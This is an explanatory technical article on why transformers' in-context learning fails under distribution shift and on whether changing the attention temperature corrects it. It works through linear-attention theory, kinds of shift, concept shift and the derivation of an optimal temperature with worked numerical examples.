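# In-context learning under distribution shift, and whether changing the attention temperature helps

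## In-context learning, distribution shift and attention temperature

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. It often fails under distribution shift, which means that the data in the prompt differ from the training data. For example, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to infer straight lines. Each prompt contained points on a line, and the model had to predict the line's height at one more position. In training, the positions, slopes and intercepts all lay between −1 and 1, and the model was almost exact on new lines of that kind. Its answers went wrong when the positions came from a wider range. The task is no harder there, because the same formula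 still gives the line from any two of its points.

One suspected cause is attention, the component that sets how much each item in the prompt contributes to an answer. A number called the attention temperature controls whether attention concentrates on a few items or spreads evenly across them. Anyone who runs the model can change this number after training, so it is an appealing remedy. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) derives a best temperature for shifted data and finds that it can bring the error close to the lowest achievable. Naim and colleagues also changed the temperature, but their models still failed. The two groups shifted the data in different ways and held their models to different standards, so whether temperature helps depends a good deal on what counts as a shift and what counts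 as success.

### Examples, query and the regression test bed

A prompt for in-context learning contains context examples, which are input-label pairs, and a query, which is a new input whose label the model must predict. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with translation. The prompt pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then gives *chien*, and the model should continue with *dog*.

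However, a correct *dog* is weak evidence of learning, because the model saw plenty of French in training and the examples may only have pointed to a skill it already had. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this skill recognition, and uses the term skill learning only for cases where the model picks up a rule that was absent from its training data. Distribution shift is also hard to establish because, as Demir and Doğan acknowledge, a language model's training text mixes so many sources that we can't easily measure how far a given prompt departs from it.

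Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on regression, the task of predicting a number from other numbers. The usual setup comes from Garg and colleagues. For every prompt, a program draws a random function from a fixed class (for instance, linear functions of 20 variables), draws random inputs and computes their labels. The transformer learns to predict each label from its input and the input-label pairs that precede it. Since every prompt uses a new function, the model has to work out the answer from the examples in the prompt.

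Their model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. With 20 context examples, just enough to determine a linear function of 20 variables, its squared error was 0.02, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 40 examples the error fell to 0.0006. Memorisation does not explain this result, because Garg and colleagues computed that even the best match among the 32 million different functions the model was trained on would give an error of about 0.2.

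Naim and colleagues give two reasons why regression suits the study of distribution shift. Experimenters know the right answer, since enough examples determine the function and a classical method recovers it exactly. They can also vary the distribution of inputs and the distribution of functions separately, while keeping the class of functions the same. However, Mao and colleagues note that most such studies use transformers with fewer than six layers, and that the training objective differs from the next-word prediction of language models. They caution that the conclusions may not hold for larger models.

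### Softmax attention and its temperature

A transformer processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the regression models of Naim and colleagues, each number is a token, so an input and its label are two tokens. The theoretical model of Demir and Doğan combines each input and its label into a single token.

Attention happens in units called heads, several to a layer. From every token, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query vector, a key and a value. (The name is unfortunate. Every token has a query vector, while "the query" is the unsolved input at the end of the prompt.) To update the token at the query position, the head compares that token's query vector with the keys of all the tokens it can attend to, and then averages their values with unequal weights:

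$$\text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{r=1}^{n}\exp(z_r/\tau)}, \qquad z_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $d$ is the key dimension (the number of entries in a key). The attention score $z_j$ measures how well the key of token $j$ matches the query. Softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into attention weights $a_j$, which are positive and add to 1. The attention temperature τ divides every score before softmax.

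Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0. At τ = 1, their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Raising τ to 2 shrinks the scores to 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and makes the weights more even. Lowering τ to 0.5 increases the scores to 6, 2 and 0 and gives the first token almost all the weight. At a given τ, the weights depend only on the gaps between scores. The first token's score is 2 higher than the second's, so its weight is exp(2/τ) times as large, or 7.4 times at τ = 1, 2.7 times at τ = 2 and 55 times at τ = 0.5.

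To express this concentration as one number, Naim and colleagues use the effective context size:

$$\text{ECS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2}$$

The effective context size equals $n$ when all $n$ weights are equal and 1 when a single token has all the weight. At τ = 1 in the example, the squared weights add up to 0.727, so the effective context size is 1/0.727, or about 1.38 tokens out of three.

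| τ | Weight, score 3 | Weight, score 1 | Weight, score 0 | Effective context size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

As τ grows without limit, every weight approaches 1/$n$, and the head's output approaches the plain average of the values, whatever the query vector. As τ approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the weight. Whether a high or low τ is better depends on the task. A model needs an effective context size near 1 to find the one relevant example in a prompt, but when it has to fit a line through scattered points, it loses information by using only one of them.

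The division by √$d$ is part of the standard transformer design. Dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more dimensions, and the division keeps the scores in a similar range for any key dimension. The model is already trained with this division, so τ = 1 denotes the model as trained. A value above 1 makes attention flatter, and a value below 1 makes it sharper. Demir and Doğan's general formula has a single divisor, a temperature that includes √$d$, but they keep τ separate from √$d$ in their tests on a GPT-2-style regression model and the language model Llama 2.

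Attention temperature is different from the sampling temperature that users of language models can set when generating text. Sampling temperature acts after the network has computed a score for every possible next word, and changes how random the choice among those words is. Attention temperature acts inside the layers and changes the computation that produces the scores. The small regression models have no sampling temperature because they output a number directly.

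### Kinds of shift

The straight-line model was trained on inputs, slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1, with exact labels and at most 41 pairs in a prompt. A test prompt can differ from the training prompts in several ways.

| Kind of shift | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift (also covariate shift) | All inputs, in the context examples and the query alike | Every position lies somewhere between −3 and 3 |
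| Query shift | The query only | The examples stay between −1 and 1, but the query is at 9 |
| Task shift | The functions to infer | Slopes and intercepts range from −10 to 10 |
| Label noise | The labels of the context examples | A point at height 0.5 appears in the prompt at 0.8 |
| Length shift | The number of items in the prompt | The prompt holds 200 pairs |

Inputs can shift without getting larger. For a model trained on positions from 0 to 1, a prompt whose positions all lie between −1 and 0 is an input shift. Label noise has a counterpart in language tasks, where the labels are words. Demir and Doğan use science questions in which some context examples have a related but wrong answer, such as "tissues" instead of "cells" for the smallest unit of an organ.

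The categories overlap in practice. The line with slope 1 and intercept 1 gives a label of 2 at input 1 and a label of 4 at input 3. Widening the range of inputs therefore also pushes labels outside their training range, as steeper lines do. When a model fails under input shift, the cause may be the unfamiliar inputs, the unfamiliar labels, or both.

Length shift matters for softmax because every added token adds a term to the denominator. Naim and colleagues show that if the top score among $n$ tokens exceeds all others by at least Δ, its token receives a weight of at least 1/(1 + ($n$ − 1)exp(−Δ)). A lead of 2 therefore guarantees a weight of at least 0.79 among three tokens, but only 0.08 among 81. A model with separate input and label tokens has 81 tokens in context when it predicts the label of the 41st pair.

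Garg and colleagues distinguish a mismatch between the training data and the prompt from a mismatch inside the prompt. They define separate distributions for the training inputs, the inputs of the context examples at test time, and the query at test time. Under input shift, the examples and the query share a distribution that differs from the training distribution. Under query shift, the query's distribution also differs from that of the examples.

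The difference affects which methods can succeed. Suppose a prompt contains many points between −3 and 3 and asks for the height at 2.5. Averaging the labels of the nearest points will come close, even though it ignores the fact that the points lie on a line. If the examples stop at 1 and the query is at 9, averaging fails, and only a method that extends the line can answer correctly. An attention head computes a weighted average, so one question is which of these situations a proposed temperature is meant to fix.

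Demir and Doğan report gains from adjusting temperature mainly under input shift and label noise. Naim and colleagues measured how much the effective context shrank under query shift, but tested temperature as a remedy under task shift. Their negative result therefore does not directly contradict Demir and Doğan's findings, nor does it directly test whether flatter attention helps under query shift, where they had seen attention concentrate.

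### Yardsticks

Least squares, the classical way to fit a line, chooses the slope and intercept that minimise the sum of squared differences between the line and the labels. If the labels are exact and there are at least two distinct points, only the true line makes this sum zero, so least squares recovers it wherever the points lie.

Naim and colleagues apply the same requirement to a transformer and call it distribution-independent in-context learning. The model's error must stay below a fixed tolerance for every function in the class, every query and every set of examples that determines the function. In-distribution in-context learning requires this only for functions and inputs from the training distributions.

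Least squares is no longer the best choice when the labels are noisy, because it fits the noise along with the function. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected error given the true distribution. For linear functions with Gaussian noise and Gaussian coefficients, it is a form of ridge regression, which Demir and Doğan write as

$$\hat{w} = \left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_w^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w\right)$$

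The rows of $X$ are the inputs of the context examples, and $y$ holds their labels, both with their averages subtracted. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficients have mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$ across tasks, and the prediction for a query $x$ is $\hat{w}^\top x$.

The formula pulls the estimate towards the coefficient's mean. For example, if a single coefficient has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and the examples' squared inputs add up to 4, a least-squares slope of 1 becomes 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the estimate is 0.998. Adding examples also moves the estimate closer to the least-squares value.

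Demir and Doğan consider a model successful at in-context learning if its error nearly matches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Under shift, that predictor is built for the new distribution, so it has information about the test data that the transformer lacks. But their criterion concerns only the average error over one test distribution, while that of Naim and colleagues covers every function and every query. A model can therefore meet Demir and Doğan's criterion and still fail the one used by Naim and colleagues.

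At the other end of the scale is the predictor that always answers zero. It gives a reference point for the normalised error, which divides the mean squared error by the mean square of the target:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat{y})^2]}{\mathbb{E}[y^2]}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the query, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over test prompts. A perfect predictor scores 0, always answering zero scores 1, and any score above 1 is worse than always answering zero. The division is needed because squared errors grow with the square of the labels even when the model's relative error stays the same. In the straight-line experiments of Naim and colleagues, a tenfold wider range of coefficients raises the mean squared error from 0.000009 to 27, which corresponds to a normalised error of 0.65.

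Garg and colleagues divide the error by the number of input variables instead. The result is the same when the inputs and coefficients have unit variance, because the mean square of the label then equals the number of variables. The two measures differ when a shift changes the scale of the inputs or coefficients, and a raw or differently scaled error cannot be compared directly with a normalised one.

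## Theory: why a trained attention layer fails on shifted inputs

Even a single attention layer without softmax fails under input shift, and it is simple enough to solve exactly. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) derives what such a layer learns from linear regression prompts, and the resulting formula for its predictions shows where the error comes from.

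### The trained solution

Without softmax, the attention scores themselves serve as weights. They can be negative, and they need not add to 1. Researchers call this linear attention. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each context example is one token that holds an input vector $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The query token holds the input $x_q$ and a zero in place of the label. The layer computes a score for each example against the query, multiplies it by the example's label, and averages the products over the $M$ examples in the prompt:

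$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (x_q^\top G\, x_i)\, y_i = x_q^\top G \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\right)$$

The matrix $G$ combines the layer's learned weights and is the same for every prompt. The second form shows that the context examples affect the prediction only through the average product of label and input.

Every training prompt has new coefficients $w$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, $N$ context examples and exact labels $w^\top x_i$. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Lambda$, a matrix that holds the variance of each input variable on its diagonal and the covariances between variables elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of such prompts. The loss is not convex, so training could in principle stop at a poor solution. They proved that from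 a suitable starting point it reaches the lowest possible loss, where

$$G = \Gamma^{-1}, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. The terms with $1/N$ vanish as the training prompts get longer, so $G$ approaches $\Lambda^{-1}$, the inverse of the training covariance.

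This matrix gives the right answer on prompts like those in training. Since each label equals $x_i^\top w$, the average of label times input is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_i x_i^\top\right) w$$

In a long prompt, the matrix in brackets approaches $\Lambda$, and the average approaches $\Lambda w$. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives $w$, so the prediction is $x_q^\top w$, the correct value.

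Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a term that falls as $1/M$, where $M$ is the test prompt length, plus one that falls as $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the training prompt length. Short training prompts therefore leave an error that lengthening the test prompt cannot remove. For example, with 20 independent inputs of variance 1 and 40 examples per training prompt, $\Gamma$ is 1.525 times the identity. Even with unlimited context examples at test time, every prediction is 0.66 times the correct value, which gives a normalised error of 0.12.

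### What happens when the inputs shift

Suppose the test inputs, examples and query alike, have covariance $\Lambda'$ instead of $\Lambda$. The average of label times input now approaches $\Lambda' w$, but $G$ is still close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. With long prompts in training and testing, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} \approx x_q^\top \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$$

The layer has inferred the coefficients $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$ instead of $w$.

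Suppose there is a single input variable with variance 1 in training, so that $G$ is 1. The test examples lie on a line through the origin with slope 2, and their inputs have variance 3. The average of label times input is 2 × 3 = 6, and multiplying by $G$ gives an inferred slope of 6. Every prediction is therefore three times the correct value, and the normalised error is (3 − 1)² = 4. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Extra context examples do not help, because they only bring the inferred slope closer to 6.

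Least squares starts from the same average but divides it by the mean squared input in the prompt, which gives 6/3 = 2. The trained layer divides by the mean squared input from training. The two methods agree when those quantities are equal, so the layer can look as if it performs least squares until the inputs change. A single layer of linear attention only multiplies and adds the numbers in the prompt, so it cannot compute the inverse of the prompt's own covariance.

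More generally, multiplying every input by a constant $c$ multiplies the inferred coefficients by $c^2$, whereas least squares is unaffected by such rescaling. Zhang and colleagues point out that the full transformers of Garg and colleagues failed in the same way, so the failure is not limited to the simplified layer.

In the example with one variable, dividing all attention scores by 3 would restore the correct slope, so a temperature correction is plausible. With several variables, a single divisor may not be enough. If one input variable has variance 3 at test time and another still has variance 1, the layer estimates true coefficients of 2 and 2 as 6 and 2. Dividing the scores by 3 would correct the first estimate but reduce the second to 2/3.

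### Why query shift and task shift do less harm

The query input $x_q$ appears only once in the formula, outside the average. If the context examples keep their training distribution, the inferred coefficients are still close to $w$ and the layer can apply them to any query. For example, if the slope is 2 and the query is 9, far outside the examples, the prediction is close to 18.

However, a small error in the slope becomes a large absolute error at a distant query. With one input of variance 1 and training prompts of 40 examples, $\Gamma$ is 1.05, and the prediction at 9 is 17.1 instead of 18, even with unlimited context. The normalised error is as small as for nearby queries, but the absolute error of 0.9 could exceed the fixed tolerance that Naim and colleagues require at every query. Short prompts can also fail because the query may be at right angles to every example's input. If the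 training inputs are independent with equal variances, all scores are then zero, and so is the prediction.

Task shift is harmless for a similar reason. The derivation holds for any $w$, including coefficients far larger than those in training. Random errors in the labels also average out in a long prompt, as long as they have mean zero and are independent of the inputs. If the labels are not a linear function of the inputs, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit.

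Here the simple layer does better than the full transformers that Naim and colleagues tested, whose error rose sharply with larger coefficients. Linear attention avoids this because labels enter its formula only as multipliers, so labels ten times as large give predictions ten times as large. The softmax and other nonlinear components of a full transformer do not generally preserve this proportion.

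### Training on varied inputs does not rescue the layer

An obvious remedy is to vary the inputs during training. Zhang and colleagues gave every training prompt its own covariance, a diagonal matrix with random variances, and again solved for the trained layer. It still has one fixed matrix for all prompts. With a single input variable and long prompts, that matrix reduces to the number

$$G = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]}$$

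where $\lambda$ is the random variance of the inputs in a prompt. In their example, $\lambda$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] = 2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] = 6$, so $G$ is 1/3. A prompt with variance $\lambda$ then leads to an inferred slope of $\lambda/3$ times the true one. The layer is correct only for prompts with variance 3. At the average variance of 1, its answers are a third of what they should be.

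The compromise is so far from the average because prompts with large variances produce large labels, and their squared errors dominate the loss. Training therefore favours a small $G$. Even with unlimited examples, the average normalised error across the training distribution is 1/3, while least squares would make no error. More training data cannot change this, since no single number is the inverse of many different variances. Larger transformers gain more from varied training inputs, as a later section describes.

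### How much variety the training tasks need

Tolerance of task shift also depends on the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew the training coefficients from a distribution that covers every direction. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied training tasks that cover only some directions, keeping the inputs standard Gaussian throughout.

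Suppose there are two input variables, and in every training task only the first affects the label. The lowest training loss then comes from a matrix $G$ that removes the second variable altogether. This costs nothing in training, but the layer cannot learn a new task that uses the second variable, however many examples it gets. In general, Kwon and colleagues let the training coefficients fill an $r$-dimensional subspace (a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane) and tested the layer on a subspace rotated by an angle θ. For unlimited prompt lengths, they proved that the expected squared error is

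$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Without noise, the normalised error is $\sin^2\theta$. A rotation of 30 degrees gives 0.25, and a rotation of 90 degrees gives 1.

If training instead uses tasks from two subspaces at right angles, with each task drawn from only one of them, the trained matrix preserves both subspaces. The layer can then learn any task in their combined span, including mixtures that never occurred in training. In the two-variable example, half the training tasks would use only the first variable and half only the second, and after training, the layer could learn a task that uses both.

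This guarantee requires long prompts. With $K$ equally frequent training subspaces at right angles to one another, the expected error stays below $\sigma^2 + \delta$ if

$$M \ge N > \bigl(K(r+\sigma^2)+1\bigr)\left(\frac{r}{\delta}-1\right)$$

For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, a normalised error below 0.05 corresponds to $\delta$ = 0.25, and the condition is met with more than 209 examples per prompt, or more than 399 with four subspaces. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter prompts may also work.

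Kwon and colleagues checked the theory on a six-layer GPT-2 model, which uses softmax attention. With enough examples, the model's error matched the formula after training on one subspace, and fell nearly to zero at every angle after training on two. They found the same pattern with curves. A model trained only on multiples of one cosine wave failed on mixtures with two other waves, but a model trained on all three waves, one per prompt, handled them. This is good evidence that the result for task shift extends beyond linear attention.

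The benefit at test time comes from covering more directions, and the number of separate subspaces matters less. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, compared overlapping subspaces with a single Gaussian distribution over the same combined span. Splitting the tasks into subspaces sped up training, mainly by shortening an early plateau in which the loss barely falls, but it did not let the layer generalise beyond the span.

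Input shift can be much more damaging than these changes of task. If the training inputs have variance 0.1 in some direction and the test inputs have variance 1 there, $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'$ equals 10 in that direction, and the inferred coefficient is ten times too large. Kwon and colleagues derive an error that grows with the inverse square of the small training variance. When the task is rotated instead, the layer never does worse than always answering zero.

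### Linear systems

When labels are vectors instead of single numbers, the training tasks need another kind of variety. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, studied a linear attention layer that infers an unknown matrix $B$ from pairs $x_i$ and $y_i = Bx_i$. (Each pair solves a linear system, and $B$ is the inverse of the system's matrix.) The layer now has two learned matrices, $P$ and $Q$, and predicts

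$$\hat{y} = P\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i^\top\right) Q\, x_q \;\approx\; P B \Lambda Q\, x_q$$

where the approximation holds for long prompts. Setting $P = I$ and $Q = \Lambda^{-1}$ gives the right answer for every $B$. For test data like the training data, Cole and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order $1/M + 1/N^2 + 1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of training tasks. The last term improves to $1/T$ under a further condition that is hard to verify.

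Narrow training data may allow other solutions. Suppose $\Lambda$ is the identity and every training matrix $B$ is a 2×2 diagonal matrix. Then $P$ = diag(2, 1) and $Q$ = diag(½, 1) also produce no training error, because the factors 2 and ½ cancel on the diagonal. They don't cancel off the diagonal, so for a new matrix whose four entries are all 1, the layer behaves as if the off-diagonal entries were 2 and ½. Cole and colleagues prove that a layer can have no training error and still fail on new matrices in this way whenever a single change of coordinates makes all training matrices diagonal but not all test matrices. They do not prove that training leads to such a solution.

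They also give two conditions that each rule out the problem. The first is that all test tasks lie within the range of the training tasks. The second is that the training matrices are varied enough that only multiples of the identity commute with every product of one system matrix and the inverse of another. Under either condition, the extra error from a task shift falls as $1/M$, so it approaches zero as the prompt gets longer. The second condition is enough for any test distribution whose matrices stay within fixed size limits.

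Their bound for input shift contains the difference between the training and test covariances, and this term does not shrink with longer prompts or more training tasks. The bound agrees with the exact calculation of Zhang and colleagues, in which the error persists, although an upper bound alone cannot prove that it does.

### When the examples and the query follow different rules

So far, the examples and the query have shared one function. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) analyses concept shift, where the context labels follow coefficients $\beta$ but the correct answer to the query follows different coefficients $\tilde\beta$. In task shift, the function is new but the examples still reveal it, whereas under concept shift a model can infer the examples' function perfectly and still answer wrongly.

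Nguyen and colleagues study ridge regression, tuned to be optimal when there is no shift. They describe the shift by two numbers: $\kappa$, the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by that of $\beta$, and θ, the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the input variables are independent with variance 1. With no examples, ridge regression predicts zero, and its error is $\kappa^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. With unlimited examples it recovers $\beta$ exactly, and its error is

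$$\lVert\beta-\tilde\beta\rVert^2 = (1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The error with unlimited examples is the smaller of the two only if $\kappa\cos\theta$ is above ½. This boundary separates a weak regime, where more examples help, from a strong regime, where they hurt. The boundary does not depend on the amount of label noise.

For a single variable with a slope of 2 in the context, the errors are:

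| Correct slope for the query | κ cos θ | Error with no examples | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

If the coefficients keep their length and only rotate, more examples start to hurt beyond 60 degrees.

When input variables have unequal variances, the error can switch between falling and rising as the context grows, because ridge regression needs fewer examples to learn the effects of high-variance variables. The error first falls and later rises if a strong shift affects only low-variance variables, but it can rise before it falls if the shift affects only high-variance variables.

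Nguyen and colleagues tested whether transformers behave this way by training an eight-layer model on noisy linear functions of 32 variables, using about a million training tasks. On new tasks with concept shift, the model's error closely followed the ridge regression theory. Longer contexts reduced this error under weak shift and increased it under strong shift.

Under concept shift, the examples may contain no information about how $\tilde\beta$ differs from $\beta$, whereas under input shift the prompt still determines the right answer. Making the model respond less to its examples could lower the error in the strong regime, but choosing how much less requires outside knowledge of the shift. Nguyen and colleagues do not propose a remedy.

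### What a theory without softmax leaves out

Linear attention has no selectivity because each example's weight depends only on that example and the query. Under softmax, raising one example's score lowers the weight of all the others. Dividing every score by the temperature τ therefore changes the relative weights in softmax attention, whereas in linear attention it only divides the prediction by τ.

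The tolerance of query shift also depends on having no softmax. Suppose the examples are at 1 and −1, with labels 2 and −2, and the query is at 9. With $G = 1$, linear attention gives the labels weights of 4.5 and −4.5, which produce the correct answer, 18. A softmax head that averages the same labels can only give an answer between −2 and 2. A full transformer can process the labels before and after attention, so this limit does not apply to the whole model, but the linear result does not guarantee that the transformer will extrapolate.

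Some of the theory may still apply to softmax. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) predicts that, as the context grows, the output of a softmax head aligns with a quantity determined by the covariance of its inputs. This prediction is for a head with fixed random weights and a very long context. In a prompt of ordinary length, a few tokens with high scores can still receive most of the attention weight.

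*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) argues that linear attention can extract only the linear part of a nonlinear task, and that other parts of the network must supply the rest. A theory of linear attention can therefore explain predictions that are too large or too small, but not the errors that arise when attention concentrates on too few examples, as Naim and colleagues observed under query shift.

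## Theory: the temperature that minimises the error

When inputs have three times their training variance, a layer of linear attention estimates coefficients as three times too large, and dividing its scores by 3 corrects the estimates. Demir and Doğan extend this correction to a layer that is closer to softmax attention. They derive the temperature that minimises the average error under a given shift and the error that remains at that temperature.

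### Approximate softmax

Exact softmax is hard to analyse because every weight is a ratio of exponentials. Demir and Doğan replace it with a first-order expansion, which treats each weight as a linear function of the scores. They expand around the point where all scores are equal and each of the $l$ tokens has a weight of 1/$l$. From there, a small increase of $\delta$ in one token's score raises that token's weight by $\delta(l-1)/l^2$ and lowers every other weight by $\delta/l^2$. Adding up the effects of all the scores, each divided by τ, gives

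$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{l} + \frac{z_i - \bar z}{l\,\tau}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average score. For three tokens with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the average is 1.33, and the two versions compare as follows:

| τ | Exact softmax weights | Approximate softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 1.44, 0.11, −0.56 |
| 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.89, 0.22, −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 |
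| 4 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.22 |

Like the exact weights, the approximate weights add to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores, but they can be negative or greater than 1. Demir and Doğan chose the approximation because it keeps the "temperature-dependent selectivity" of softmax. The approximation is accurate only when the differences between scores are small compared with τ.

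### Temperature as a divisor of the prediction

The model is a single attention layer whose prompts have the same format as those of the linear layer, with $l$ tokens including the query. The score of example $i$ is $x_i^\top M x_q$, where the matrix $M$ combines the key and query-vector weights. The value of each token is its label times a number $v$. (In the general model the inputs also contribute to the values, which matters only if the coefficients have a nonzero average across tasks.) With approximate softmax weights, the prediction is

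$$\hat y = v\,\bar y + \frac{1}{\tau}\, x_q^\top G \left(\frac{1}{l}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\right), \qquad G = vM$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar x$ are the average label and input in the prompt, and $M$ is symmetric. The second term is the formula for linear attention with two changes: it has a factor of 1/τ, and it subtracts the average input from each input.

The subtraction protects the layer against a shift in the mean of the inputs. Suppose there is one input variable with variance 1, the true slope is 2 and $G$ is 1. If the mean of the inputs moves from 0 to 3, the average of label times input rises from 2 to 2 × (1 + 9) = 20, and linear attention gives a slope of 20. With the average subtracted, it still gives 2. Exact softmax is less well protected because the gap between two scores is proportional to the query input. When queries lie around 3, the gaps widen and attention becomes sharper.

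Demir and Doğan do not train this layer. They choose weights that imitate ridge regression, but with the average covariance of the training inputs, $\hat\Lambda$, in place of each prompt's own covariance:

$$G = \left(\hat\Lambda + \frac{\sigma^2}{l}\Sigma_w^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in training and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the training coefficients. For long prompts, $G$ approaches the inverse of the training covariance, as in the layer that Zhang and colleagues solved.

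The term $v\bar y$ pulls the prediction towards a multiple of the average label, and ridge regression has no such term. To remove it, Demir and Doğan set $v$ to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input variables, and multiply $M$ by $d$. This keeps the product $G$ the same, while $v\bar y$ vanishes as $d$ grows.

The prediction is then $p/\tau$, where $p$ is the prediction at $\tau = 1$. A higher temperature flattens the approximate weights, but it only moves the prediction towards zero. Dividing the layer's output by $\tau$ would do the same.

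### The error and its minimum

The error formula follows from expanding a square. If $y$ is the correct label of the query, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y-\frac{p}{\tau}\right)^2\right] = \frac{A}{\tau^2}-\frac{B}{\tau}+C, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[p^2],\quad B=2\,\mathbb{E}[p\,y],\quad C=\mathbb{E}[y^2]$$

The derivative with respect to τ is zero at

$$\tau^* = \frac{2A}{B}, \qquad \text{where the error is } C-\frac{B^2}{4A}$$

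This is a minimum as long as $B$ is positive, which means that predictions and labels tend to have the same sign.

$C$ is the error of always predicting zero, so a layer at its best temperature has an average error of at most $C$. Dividing the minimum error by $C$ gives a normalised error of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and labels, calculated without subtracting their means. Changing τ multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so temperature can correct only errors of scale.

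Setting τ too high is safer than setting it too low. At twice the best value, the layer keeps three quarters of its advantage over predicting zero. At half the best value it has no advantage, and below that it does worse than predicting zero. A layer left at τ = 1 therefore does worse than predicting zero whenever its best temperature is above 2.

The contribution of Demir and Doğan is to calculate $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the distributions. If inputs and coefficients have mean zero, and $\Lambda'$, $\Sigma_w$ and $\sigma^2$ now describe the test data,

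$$A=\operatorname{tr}\left(\Lambda' G F G\right), \qquad F=\Lambda'\Sigma_w\Lambda'+\frac{\sigma^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_w\Lambda')}{l}\,\Lambda'$$

$$B=2\operatorname{tr}\left(\Lambda' G\Lambda'\Sigma_w\right), \qquad C=\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda'\Sigma_w)+\sigma^2$$

The first part of $F$ is what an unlimited prompt would give. The second part comes from the limited number of examples and contains the label noise and chance correlations among the inputs. To calculate it, Demir and Doğan need the average of a product of two sample covariance matrices. They get this from Isserlis' theorem, which expresses fourth moments of Gaussian variables in terms of their covariances.

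The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, coefficients and noise, with bounded means and with variances in every direction between two positive constants. The prompt length $l$ and the dimension $d$ both grow without limit, so Demir and Doğan can drop several smaller terms. Under these assumptions, the test distribution can differ from the training distribution in any way, because the training data enter the derivation only through the fixed weights.

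### Evenly scaled shifts

The formula becomes much simpler if training uses independent inputs and coefficients with variance 1, and a shift changes all variances by the same factor. Let the test inputs have variance $a$, the test coefficients variance $b$ and the label noise variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\tau^* \approx a+\frac{1}{l}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+a\,d\right)$$

The first term, $a$, corrects the shift itself, and is the same divisor as for linear attention with a long prompt.

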